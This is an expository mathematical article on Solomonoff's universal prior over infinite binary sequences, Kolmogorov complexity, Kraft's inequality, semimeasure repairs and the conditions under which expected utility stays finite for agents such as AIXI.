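# Universal priors over infinite sequences, bounded utility and exponential discounting: when expected utility is finite

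## Background: programs, infinite histories and expected value

A universal prior assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s using the computer programs that print them. Each program has a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a string with a short program receives far more probability than a string whose programs are all long. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in 1964 as a general method of prediction. Researchers later used it to calculate the expected utility of a choice for an agent that knows almost nothing about its world in advance. Expected utility is the average utility of all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. When there are infinitely many histories and each may go on forever, this average can be infinite or undefined.

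For example, let 1 stand for a good day and 0 for a day on which nothing of value happens. The history 1111… is then a world in which the good days never end, and a program for it needs little more than one instruction in a loop. Suppose that on some machine this program is 10 bits long. The prior then gives the history a probability of at least 2^-10, or 1/1024. If every good day is worth 1 and the values add up, the first T days of this history contribute at least T/1024 to the expected utility. This contribution grows without limit as T increases, so the expected utility is infinite whatever happens in the other histories. It therefore can't help us choose between actions, because adding a good day in another history leaves the total infinite. If there are also bad days worth −1, the history in which bad days never end has a program of about the same length, and the expected utility becomes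 infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

One remedy is to cap how good or bad a whole history can be. Another is to discount, so that later days count for less. If each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, the endless run of good days is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and its contribution drops to 10/1024, a little under 0.01.

### Histories and their probabilities

An infinite string of 0s and 1s can represent a complete history of the world. A fixed code turns the state of the world at each step into bits, and the steps continue forever. Squark (2015) claimed in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* that any imaginable reality can be encoded this way. Some mathematical structures are too large for any such code, but Squark set them aside, arguing that whatever an agent perceives in a finite time fits into finitely many bits.

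There are uncountably many infinite sequences, which means that no list, even an endless one, contains them all. A probability distribution over them therefore cannot in general consist of one number per sequence. The usual construction starts from finite beginnings instead. For a finite string x, the cylinder of x is the set of all infinite sequences that begin with x. The cylinder of 10, for instance, holds every history with a good first day and an empty second one. As Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out, an assignment p of probabilities to cylinders has to meet two conditions:

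- the cylinder of the empty string, which contains every sequence, has probability 1;
- p(x) = p(x0) + p(x1) for every finite string x, so that the probability of a beginning divides without remainder between its two continuations.

The assignment then extends uniquely, by Carathéodory's theorem, to every set built from cylinders by taking complements and countable unions. These sets include the set of sequences that contain a 1 and the set of sequences that have only 0s from some point on. The extended assignment is a probability measure.

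The simplest example is the fair-coin measure, which gives each cylinder of an n-symbol string the probability 2^-n. Under it any single sequence has probability zero, because the sequence lies inside cylinders whose probabilities shrink towards nothing. The universal prior M behaves differently. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine, fed with fair coin flips, prints something beginning with x. The strings 1, 11, 111 and so on are all beginnings of what the 10-bit program prints, so none of them ever falls below 1/1024, and the single history 1111… keeps a positive probability. (M does not quite satisfy the second condition, because some programs print x and then nothing more. It needs a repair before it is a probability measure on infinite sequences.)

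### Expected value as a sum and as an integral

With finitely many outcomes, expected value is the sum of their values weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-four chance of 8 and a three-in-four chance of 0 have an expected value of 2. The same method works for infinite sequences if the utility depends only on the first n symbols. There are then 2^n possible beginnings, and the expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its cylinder.

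Most utilities of interest depend on the whole sequence, so their expected value is an integral rather than a sum. Suppose a 1 at step t is worth 2^-t, with t starting at 1, and sequences follow the fair-coin measure. A sequence starting with 0 is worth between 0 and 1/2, and one starting with 1 is worth between 1/2 and 1, so the expected value lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Considering the first two symbols narrows the range to between 3/8 and 5/8, and considering the first n gives bounds of 1/2 - 2^-(n+1) and 1/2 + 2^-(n+1). As n grows, both bounds converge to 1/2, which is the value of the integral.

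Without the factor 2^-t, this procedure fails at the first step, because sequences that share a beginning of any length may contain any number of further 1s, so there is no upper bound. The lower bound after n symbols is n/2, which grows without limit. An undiscounted sum can therefore diverge even under quite ordinary measures, without any need for short programs. The universal prior gives positive probability to every sequence that some program prints, so expected utility cannot be finite if the utility function assigns infinite value to even one of them, and no adjustment of the prior can exclude that sequence.

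### Machines, programs and the complexity of a number

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the theory fixes a universal machine, an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer once it has a description of it. For infinite outputs the machine must be monotone, which Neth describes as reading its program from a one-way input tape and writing on a one-way output tape that it cannot edit. A machine that prints for ever never finishes its output, so whatever it has printed so far must already be final. Neth gives the example of a two-line Python program that prints 0 in an endless loop. Printing ten 0s and then 1s for ever takes a counter and a second loop, so the program is longer and gets a smaller weight. Another language could reverse that order, so the weights depend on the choice of machine.

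For a finite output such as a whole number n, the corresponding measure is the prefix Kolmogorov complexity K(n). *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) defines it as the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal self-delimiting machine print n. On a self-delimiting machine, no working program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where a program ends without a special marker. Changing to another universal machine of this kind shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on n. No algorithm computes K exactly. One can run more and more programs and record the shortest that has printed n, but a shorter one may still be running.

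An upper bound on K(n) is easy to get, and much of the later argument about time rests on it. In binary, n has about log n digits, with logarithms to base 2. Those digits alone are not a self-delimiting program, since the machine would not know when to stop reading. So the program first announces how many digits are coming, in a code that spends two bits on each bit of the announcement: the bit itself, followed by 0 if more are to come and by 1 if it was the last. The number 13 is 1101 in binary and has four digits. Four is 100 in binary, which becomes 10 00 01, and the full code is 1000011101, ten bits in all. In general the announcement costs about 2 log log n bits and the digits cost log n, so

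K(n) ≤ log n + 2 log log n + c,

where the constant c covers the instructions for decoding. For n equal to one million this comes to about 29 bits plus the constant.

The bound is close to K(n) for most numbers but far too high for some. For n = 2^1000 it gives about 1,020 bits, yet a program can compute that number from the exponent alone, and specifying 1,000 takes only about 17 bits plus a constant. K(n) therefore grows slowly overall but drops sharply at numbers with a regular structure. K(n) matters here because a program that singles out step n of a history must in some way contain n. The bound implies that the weight 2^-K(n) is at least a constant times 1/(n (log n)²), which shrinks far more slowly than 0.9^n or any other decaying exponential. Gács derives from the self-delimiting property that these weights still sum to at most 1 over all n.

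### Utility functions and discounting

A utility function here assigns a number to a complete history, and it need not be a sum over time. One of Squark's examples gives 1 to every history in which somebody ever presses a certain button and 0 to every other history. A commenter doubted that the utility of a being who might live for ever could be bounded, that is, confined between two fixed finite numbers. Squark answered with a function that gives T years of life the value 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a fixed number of years, and gives endless life the value 2. A longer life always has a higher value, and endless life is worth over 1 more than any finite life, yet nothing exceeds 2. However, any two very long finite lives have almost the same value, which is roughly what defenders of unbounded utility refuse to accept.

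When utility comes from separate time steps, it is a weighted sum of the values at each step, and a discount sequence gives the weights. The most familiar choice is the exponential discount γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. If t starts at 0 and every per-step value lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so discounting is one way to make utility bounded.

With exponential discounting, the sum can stay finite even if per-step values grow, provided they grow slowly enough. Squark's main example is an agent inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent wants as many gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) as possible. Squark counts the gliders within the region the agent can influence and multiplies the count at time t by an exponential factor. Influence from a single cell reaches at most (2t + 1)² cells in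 t steps, and the exponential factor shrinks faster than any such power of t grows. When a reader asked what the factor was for, Squark replied that the sum over time would diverge without it.

### Where the question came from

Solomonoff was working on prediction, where infinite utilities do not arise because the probability of the next symbol, given the symbols so far, is a ratio of two finite numbers. According to Gács, Solomonoff introduced both program-length complexity and the prior to solve the problem of inductive inference. Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at complexity independently, and Leonid Levin later gave the prior M its general mathematical characterisation.

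Marcus Hutter introduced value into the theory of universal priors in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). He describes an agent that interacts with an environment in cycles, each time acting and then receiving a perception that includes a numerical reward. If the agent knew the true probabilities of the environment, then under ordinary decision theory it should choose the action with the highest expected sum of rewards. Hutter replaced these unknown probabilities with a universal prior over environments, and the resulting ideal agent became known as AIXI.

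Hutter's formula sums rewards only up to a lifespan m, so the sum is finite if rewards are bounded. Hutter wanted m to be infinite but held that a naive limit does not work. Hutter thought exponential discounting solves the mathematical problem but is "no real solution", because it imposes a fixed effective horizon beyond which the agent hardly plans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) later proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, by which AIXI scores highest.

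The question in its present form comes from a 2015 LessWrong post by Squark, an earlier account of Vanessa Kosoy, who now works on the mathematical theory of agents. The post treats universes as infinite binary sequences, puts Solomonoff's prior on them, and writes expected utility as an integral over them. Its setting is updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges its whole way of behaving by expectations under the prior and does not revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. Squark addresses convergence in one sentence, by assuming that the utility function is bounded. Squark then considers how the prior affects time discounting, and argues that an agent whose utility function gives little weight to the distant future would still care a good deal about it, since the distant future of one sequence is the beginning of another.

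Commenters questioned the choice of prior. One wanted to assign positive probability to universes that no program can generate, and saw no strong argument for caring about the parts of reality exactly in proportion to Solomonoff's weights. Squark replied that a computable agent cannot directly evaluate uncomputable hypotheses anyway, but conceded that the choice of prior is as arbitrary as the choice of utility function and depends just as much on the particular agent.

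### A universe or a stream of observations

Hutter and Squark use nearly the same mathematics to model different things. In Hutter's model, the sequence is what one agent perceives in each cycle, and the programs are environments that respond to its actions. In Squark's, the sequence is an entire universe, with no agent singled out. Readers of the 2015 post confused the two, and Squark had to explain that the sequence was not a record of anyone's observations.

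The probabilities differ between the readings. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel point out that predicting what an agent will see requires "bridge rules" as well as the laws of physics. These rules locate the agent in the universe and translate physical states into, say, the pixel values of its camera. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws and the initial state need 1,000 bits and the bridge rules another 200. Then a program that prints the universe has a weight of 2^-1000, while a program that computes the universe and prints the agent's observations has a weight of 2^-1200. The hypothesis "physics changes as soon as all the pixels go black" is a short addition to a program that prints pixels, but a long addition to one that prints a universe, because that program must first specify which lump of matter is the camera. Kosoy and Appel regard this as a defect of the observational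 reading, because throwing a towel over a camera should not make an agent doubt the laws of nature.

An agent whose sequence consists of perceptions and rewards can value only what appears in them, whereas a utility function on universes can also depend on things that nobody ever observes. Such a function must specify how to identify those things in the sequence. For example, to consider universes other than its own grid, the glider-counting agent needs a fixed code for reading Game of Life histories out of arbitrary binary sequences. Its utility then depends on how well the decoded cells obey the rules of the game.

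The two readings also count time from different points. For Hutter's agent, step t is its own t-th cycle, so a discount γ^t starts when the agent begins to act. In Squark's setting, t counts from the start of the sequence, which may be long before any agent exists. Squark concluded that a common argument for exponential discounting, that it treats all starting times alike, is much weaker in this setting because a sequence with a definite first symbol has no such symmetry to preserve.

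## From program lengths to probabilities over infinite sequences

Weights of 2^-length can serve as probabilities only if their total is finite, which depends on which strings count as programs. If a machine accepted every finite binary string as a program, there would be 2^n programs of length n, each with weight 2^-n. The programs of each length would together weigh 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) uses the same sum to show that K(x), the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x, can exceed the length of x by more than any constant. Otherwise the weights 2^-K(x) would also have an infinite total, but they sum to at most 1.

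### Kraft's inequality

The bound of 1 comes from the rule that no program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality states that if p₁, p₂, … is any prefix-free set of binary strings, finite or infinite, with lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, then

2^-ℓ₁ + 2^-ℓ₂ + … ≤ 1.

The proof assigns each program p the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with p. This interval has length 2^-ℓ(p). For p = 10, it runs from 1/2 to 3/4. Two such intervals overlap only if one contains the other, which happens only when one program is a prefix of the other. The intervals of a prefix-free set therefore never overlap, and since they all fit into a segment of length 1, their lengths add up to at most 1. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates this with the code 0, 10, 110, 111, whose intervals have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and fill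 the segment exactly.

The length of p's interval is also the probability that an endless run of fair coin flips begins with p. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) proves the inequality using cylinders of infinite sequences instead of intervals. No run of flips can begin with two different members of a prefix-free set, so the probabilities of beginning with each member sum to at most 1.

Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free set of strings with exactly those lengths. Gács sorts the lengths from shortest to longest and cuts adjacent intervals of size 2^-ℓ from the left end of the segment. The sorting ensures that each interval starts at a multiple of its own size, so it is the interval of some binary string. The lengths 1, 2, 3, 3 give back the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111.

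Making programs self-delimiting makes them longer. One of Bédard's codes represents an arbitrary string of n bits as n zeros, then a 1, then the string itself, for 2n + 1 bits in all. The 2^n strings of length n now have a combined weight of 2^n × 2^-(2n+1) = 2^-(n+1). Summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …, that is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The total is no longer infinite because the extra n + 1 bits, which encode the string's length, reduce the weight of long strings.

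### A list of programs, or a machine fed with coin flips

There are two ways to get from weights on programs to probabilities on infinite sequences, and informal accounts often run them together.

The simpler construction uses a prefix-free list of programs that each print an infinite sequence. It gives every sequence the total weight of the listed programs that print it. The probability of a finite beginning x is then the weight of all listed programs whose output begins with x, divided by the weight of the whole list.

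Such a list contains only computable sequences, and there are countably many of those because there are countably many programs. Any countable set of sequences has probability 0 under fair coin flips. For any ε > 0, one can cover the first sequence with a cylinder of probability at most ε/2, the second with one of probability at most ε/4, and so on, so that the whole cover has probability at most ε. A prior over this list therefore assigns probability 1 to a set that has probability 0 under fair coin flips. An agent with this prior is certain from the start that no part of its world's history is due to chance.

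The universal prior M comes from a machine rather than a list. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes a monotone machine with a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape and a work tape it can use freely. The input tape holds an infinite sequence of coin flips instead of a finished program, and the machine reads them as needed. The early flips usually act as instructions and the later ones as data, but nothing on the tape marks where the instructions end and the data begins.

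*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) explains that each program on a prefix machine has a single output. A monotone machine may keep printing without reading more input, so the input 1 can yield 1, then 11, then 111, without end.

M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

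*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) defines a program as minimal for x if it consists of exactly the coin flips that the machine has read when it writes the last symbol of x. Without this restriction, the sum of the programs' weights would be infinite. If p makes the machine print x, so does p followed by any other bits, and the extensions of p at each length have the same combined weight as p. The minimal programs for a given x are prefix-free, so Kraft's inequality applies and M(x) is at most 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) notes that the machine's programs as a whole need not be prefix-free. A minimal program for a longer string may extend one for a shorter string.

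The extra flips allow M to cover worlds that are partly random. Lattimore and colleagues discuss sequences in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. A monotone machine can produce them by repeatedly reading one flip and printing it twice. If the instruction to do this takes ℓ bits, a 1,000-bit string with this pattern has a probability of at least 2^-(ℓ+500). The instruction "copy the flips" would contribute only 2^-(k+1000) to that probability, where k is the instruction's length in bits.

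The coin need not be fair. In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Sterkenburg (2015) replaced the fair flips with bits from any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. The priors obtained from all universal machines compatible with such a source form exactly the same class as before. Sterkenburg thinks this weakens the common claim that M rests on a principle of indifference between programs of equal length, since a biased coin produces the same class.

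### A toy machine

A small example makes the definition concrete. The toy machine has four instructions, with Bédard's four codewords:

- 0 prints 000… for ever;
- 10 prints 0101… for ever;
- 110 prints a single 1 and then nothing more;
- 111 copies all remaining coin flips to the output.

M(0) is the sum of the weights of the minimal programs for 0, the shortest inputs that make the machine print a 0 first. These are 0, 10 and 1110, where 1110 is the copy instruction followed by one flip that came up 0, so M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The minimal programs for 1 are 110 and 1111, so M(1) = 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16. The same method gives M for strings of length two.

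| Beginning x | Minimal programs | M(x) | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 10, 1110 | 13/16 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 110, 1111 | 3/16 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0, 11100 | 17/32 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 10, 11101 | 9/32 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 11110 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 11111 | 1/32 | 1/4 |

M(00) and M(01) add up to 26/32, which is M(0). But M(10) and M(11) add up to 1/16, while M(1) is 3/16, because the program 110 prints a 1 and then stops.

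On the same machine, the list would contain only 0 and 10. After dividing by their total weight of 3/4, the sequence 000… would have probability 2/3 and 0101… would have probability 1/3, so a history that starts with 1 would have probability 0. M gives such histories positive probability through the copy instruction, which spreads a weight of 1/8 evenly over all infinite sequences, so that no single sequence gets a positive share of it.

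### M as a mixture of hypotheses

The toy machine's prior is a weighted average of four hypotheses: the history is 000… (weight 1/2), 0101… (weight 1/4), a 1 and then nothing (weight 1/8), or a run of fair coin flips (weight 1/8). So M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 + (1/8 × 1/2), which is 13/16 again.

A universal machine allows the same regrouping on a larger scale. In the standard construction, the machine first reads a self-delimiting code I(i) for the number i, and then behaves like the i-th monotone machine on whatever input follows. Every program with any output therefore splits in exactly one way into a code and a remainder. Collecting the programs that share a code gives

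M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(I(i)) λᵢ(x), summed over all i,

where λᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i prints something beginning with x when its input is fair coin flips. The codes are prefix-free, so the weights 2^-ℓ(I(i)) sum to at most 1.

The hypotheses λᵢ are precisely the lower semicomputable semimeasures (apart from a technicality about the empty string). A semimeasure assigns the empty string a value of at most 1, and its values for x0 and x1 add up to at most its value for x. It is lower semicomputable if some algorithm produces rising lower bounds that converge to its values, though the algorithm need not indicate how close the bounds are. Every λᵢ is lower semicomputable because one can run machine i on all finite inputs in parallel and add the weight of each minimal input found to make it print x.

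Conversely, Levin showed that every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν comes from some monotone machine. Sterkenburg describes how to build the machine in stages. Whenever the lower bound for ν(x) rises above the weight of the inputs that already lead to x, the construction assigns more inputs to x, taking them from those that so far lead only to the string one symbol shorter. The semimeasure condition ensures that enough of these remain.

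M is therefore a weighted average of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. These include every computable probability measure, such as certainty about one computable sequence, a coin with any computable bias, or a physical law with random noise. So a prior over deterministic programs with random input is the same as a prior over probabilistic laws.

Mathematicians had long known that the coin-flip definition and the mixture definition agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that the two define exactly the same set of priors. Given any mixture with positive, lower semicomputable weights that sum to at most 1, they construct a universal machine whose M equals the mixture on every non-empty string. Their proof breaks each weight into powers of 1/2, finds a codeword of matching length for each power, and uses that codeword to start the corresponding machine. Finding the codewords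 relies on the converse of Kraft's inequality, but the lengths arrive one at a time, so the proof cannot sort them first. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* treats this as a memory allocation problem and meets each request by splitting off the space needed from the smallest free interval that is large enough.

### Dominance

Since every term in the mixture is non-negative, dropping all but one can only lower the sum. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν there is thus a code I(j) with

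M(x) ≥ 2^-ℓ(I(j)) ν(x) for every finite string x.

This property is called dominance. Hutter writes the constant as 2^-K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for ν. The constant depends on the hypothesis ν but not on x, so it stays the same however long the history becomes. On the toy machine, M(x) is always at least 1/8 of the fair-coin probability of x. If a law of nature takes 1,000 bits to state, M gives each finite history at least 2^-1000 times the probability that the law gives it.

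M gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis, which makes it attractive for prediction but creates a difficulty for expected utility. If a utility function is never negative, its expected value under M is at least 2^-K(ν) times its expected value under any computable probability measure ν. If the expectation is infinite under even one such ν, it is therefore infinite under M, even when the factor is as small as 2^-1000. For example, the undiscounted number of good days has an infinite expected value under fair coin flips, so it also has one under M. A utility function with a finite expectation under one computable measure can still have an infinite expectation under M, because M also includes all the other computable measures.

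Replacing M with another prior that dominates all computable measures would not avoid the incomputability. Hutter proves that no semimeasure with this property has values that an algorithm can compute to any desired accuracy.

### Sequences that keep their probability for ever

Every sequence that some program prints, such as an endless run of good days, has positive probability under M, even if it is infinite. The shortest such program gives the best lower bound on this probability. Its length is the monotone complexity Km of the sequence, so the sequence and each of its prefixes have probability at least 2^-Km.

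Under fair coin flips, every infinite sequence has probability zero, including 000… and 0101…, which *Around Kolmogorov complexity* mentions as sequences that intuitively could not come from tossing a coin. The toy machine's prior sets these two apart by giving them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4.

Periodic sequences have especially high probabilities because a program for one needs only the repeating block and an instruction to keep printing it. For a block of k symbols, this takes about k + 2 log k bits plus a constant, where the 2 log k bits encode the block's length. A block of ten symbols takes 18 bits plus the constant, with ten for the block and eight for its length. The probability of the resulting sequence therefore stays at or above a constant times 2^-18, however many times the block repeats. There are 2^k possible blocks of length k, so even for large k, the sequences that repeat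 with period k have a combined probability of at least a constant times 1/k².

The guarantee depends on the machine being universal. The toy machine has no instruction for 111…, and can produce it only if every copied flip comes up 1. From the second symbol on, a run of n ones has probability 2^-(n+3), which approaches zero as n grows. A universal machine has some program for 111…, which keeps the probability from approaching zero.

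The effect also shows up in the probability of each next symbol. On the toy machine, the first 0 has probability 13/16. After one 0, the probability of another is 17/26, or about 0.65. It rises to 33/34 after two 0s and 65/66 after three. These probabilities approach 1 so quickly that their infinite product is still 1/2. More generally, Hutter shows that for any computable sequence, the total surprise, which is the sum of −log M over the successive symbols, is at most Km bits. If the pattern instead had a constant 1% chance of breaking at each step, its probability after t steps would be 0.99^t, which tends to zero.

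M differs in this respect from the weights 2^-K(x) on finite strings. A program that prints exactly n zeros and halts must in some way contain n, so the weight of that string is roughly 2^-K(n), which tends to zero as n grows. A program that prints zeros forever doesn't have to contain n. Lattimore and colleagues cite a result by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky showing that the ratio of the halting weight to M tends to zero along every infinite sequence, computable or not. A prior built from M therefore applies no discount of its own to the later steps of a lawful history.

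## Programs that stop printing: the missing probability and its repairs

It is tempting to say that weights of 2^-length simply give a probability measure on infinite sequences. M, however, is only a semimeasure. Some inputs make the machine print x and then halt, or enter a loop in which it never prints again, so their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). The probability lost at x is

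L(x) = M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1).

On the toy machine, program 110 prints a single 1 and stops. The probability lost at the string 1 is therefore L(1) = 3/16 − 1/32 − 1/32 = 1/8, and none is lost at any other string. A universal machine loses probability at every string x, as Lattimore and colleagues point out, because some program prints x and then prints nothing more.

Along a computable sequence, M's probability for the correct next symbol tends to 1, so the fraction of probability lost tends to 0. But at some strings almost all the probability is lost. Lattimore and colleagues construct such a string by fixing a number n, starting from the empty string and computing rising lower bounds for M. As soon as the bound for one continuation exceeds 2^-n, they extend the string by the other symbol and repeat. Each extension discards more than 2^-n of probability, so the process must end at some string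 z whose two continuations each have probability at most 2^-n. But z itself has probability at least a constant times 2^-K(n), because a program given only n can carry out the procedure and print z. The fraction that survives beyond z is therefore at most a constant times 2^(1−n+K(n)). Since K(n) is at most about 2 log n, for n = 30 this bound is roughly two millionths times a constant. By joining such strings end to end, they obtain an infinite sequence along which the surviving fraction repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero.

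### Why the silent programs have to stay

No algorithm can identify all the programs that stop printing, so none can carry out the obvious remedy of removing them. A program that has been silent for a million steps may print its next symbol one step later, and a general method for telling whether a program will print again would solve the halting problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, similarly note that, when M is viewed as a mixture of hypotheses, no algorithm can separate the programs that compute true probability measures from those that compute defective ones.

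No true measure can both dominate all computable measures and be approximable from below, so a cleverer construction would not help either. The probabilities that a measure gives to the strings of length n add up to 1. Lower bounds for all but one of these strings therefore give an upper bound for the remaining one, so a measure that is approximable from below is computable. But no computable prior dominates all computable measures, as the previous section noted. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof, which constructs a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. If the prior is computable, so is this sequence, and a dominant prior would have to give every initial segment of it at least some fixed positive probability. But the prior gives the first t symbols a probability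 of at most 2^-t, which tends to 0 as t grows.

M is a semimeasure and is not additive. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity, since allowing them lets the class contain a universal element that dominates every member. On this view, the lost probability need not represent anything in the world. A definition of expected value must still specify how to treat it, and the literature offers four ways.

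### Rescaling the infinite outputs

Péter Gács's measure mixture keeps only the inputs that make the machine print for ever. Its value at x is

M̄(x) = lim M(xy), summed over all strings y of length n, as n goes to infinity.

A program that prints exactly k symbols contributes nothing to M(xy) once xy is longer than k, so the limit removes its contribution. The resulting function M̄ satisfies M̄(x) = M̄(x0) + M̄(x1) for every string x, but its total is below 1. Dividing by that total makes it a probability measure.

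On the toy machine, the total falls from 1 to 7/8. Only the copy instruction can now produce a history that begins with 1, and such histories have weight 1/16. The probability that the first bit is 1 therefore becomes (1/16)/(7/8) = 1/14.

This repair conditions M on the history never ending. It divides everything by the same constant, so the relative weights of infinite histories don't change. For example, the sequence 000… is still twice as probable as 0101… after rescaling. The drawback is that even the prior's prediction of the first symbol uses information about the whole infinite future. The program that prints 1 and stops makes a good prediction about the first bit, but rescaling discards it because it prints nothing more.

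### Normalising step by step

Solomonoff's own repair divides again at every string. It sets M_norm to 1 at the empty string and then, for each symbol a,

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) × M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

At each step, the two continuations share the missing probability in the ratio M already gave them. On the toy machine, no probability is missing at the start, so the first bit is 1 with probability 3/16, as under M. This is more than twice the probability that rescaling gives. After a 1, the two continuations have equal weight, so each receives half of the 3/16. The copy instruction receives all of the 1/8 lost to the silent program.

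M_norm is never smaller than M, so it still dominates every computable measure. It can also predict better. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, M_norm's probability for the correct even bit tends to 1. The same holds for any pattern that a computable rule predicts correctly whenever it makes a prediction. But if the odd bits follow the sequence built above to lose nearly all its probability, M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1, because M keeps losing too much probability. This surprised the researchers, because other known results on prediction did not depend on normalisation.

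Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is not unique, though they find it the most attractive. One could, for example, first normalise every hypothesis in the mixture that continues to make predictions, and then adjust the weights. Sterkenburg questions the purpose of the repair, since M_norm is no longer approximable from below, and anyone willing to accept that could instead take a mixture of all computable measures, which is a true measure from the outset. Sterkenburg also asks why one would not mix all measures that, like M_norm, an algorithm can approximate in the limit. Part of the answer is that no measure of this kind dominates all the others, a theorem that Hutter proved and Schmidhuber published in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. The larger mixture would therefore be harder to compute than M_norm.

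### How hard each version is to compute

Leike and Hutter worked out exactly how far each version is from being computable. A quantity is limit computable if some algorithm produces guesses that converge to it, even if the guesses move up and down and we can never tell how close they are. Beyond this level, producing guesses that converge requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts.

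| Prior | Probability of a string | Probability of the next symbols, given the past |
|---|---|---|
| M | approximable from below | limit computable |
| M_norm | limit computable | limit computable |
| Measure mixture M̄ | approximable from above with a halting oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |
| M̄, rescaled | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |

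Leike and Hutter also prove that no easier level suffices, although for M̄ and its rescaled version they show this only for specially designed universal machines. For every number n, one such machine has a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs the n-th computation on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing another 0 each time it halts. The program prints forever exactly when the n-th computation halts on every input. The rest of the machine treats each string the same as the string with its 0s and 1s exchanged. M̄ therefore gives the string 1…10 more probability than 0…01 exactly when the program prints forever. An algorithm whose guesses converged to M̄ would determine in the limit which computations halt on every input, and no algorithm can do that.

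M has no advantage over M_norm for prediction. The probability of the next symbol is a ratio, and raising the lower bound for the denominator lowers the ratio, so the two priors are equally hard to use. M's advantage matters for an agent that takes expectations under the prior itself, such as Squark's updateless agent, because it never needs the ratio.

### Counting finite histories as outcomes

Instead of redistributing the lost probability, one can give it an outcome of its own. The outcome space then contains all finite strings as well as all infinite sequences. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure with value 1 at the empty string corresponds to exactly one probability measure P on this larger space for which

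M(x) = P(some finite string that begins with x) + P(some infinite sequence that begins with x),

where x counts as one of the finite strings that begin with x. It follows that P gives x itself, as a complete history, the probability L(x). The distinction matters when reading M: as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses, a semimeasure's value at x is the probability that x is a prefix of the output, not the probability of observing x and nothing else. On the toy machine, the complete history "1" has probability 1/8 and the infinite histories share 7/8.

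Hay (2007) had already proved the correspondence in a master's thesis, *Universal Semimeasures*, which illustrates it with a pair of coins. Both coins are tossed at each step. If the first shows 0, the next symbol is 0; if both show 1, it is 1; otherwise the history ends. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and there is no next symbol with probability 1/4. The history starts with 01 with probability 1/8 and consists of exactly 01 with probability 1/32. Every history ends with probability 1, so rescaling the infinite outputs would mean dividing zero by zero. Including finite strings among the outcomes avoids this problem. Wyeth and Hutter add an extension of M to a semimeasure on all measurable sets of infinite sequences, which they need to define integrals.

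This repair changes the least of the four because it leaves every probability unchanged. However, it requires the utility function to assign values to histories that stop, and a function defined only on infinite sequences, like those in Squark's post, does not. The probability of stopping at x is a difference between quantities that can be approximated only from below, so it cannot be approximated from below. Wyeth and Hutter show that the same can be true of an expected utility, even when the utility function is computable.

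### Lost probability as death

For an agent that receives a perception and a reward in each cycle, a history that stops can be interpreted as the agent's death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death at time t as the absence of a perception at time t, after which the agent can't act again. The missing probability is the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies.

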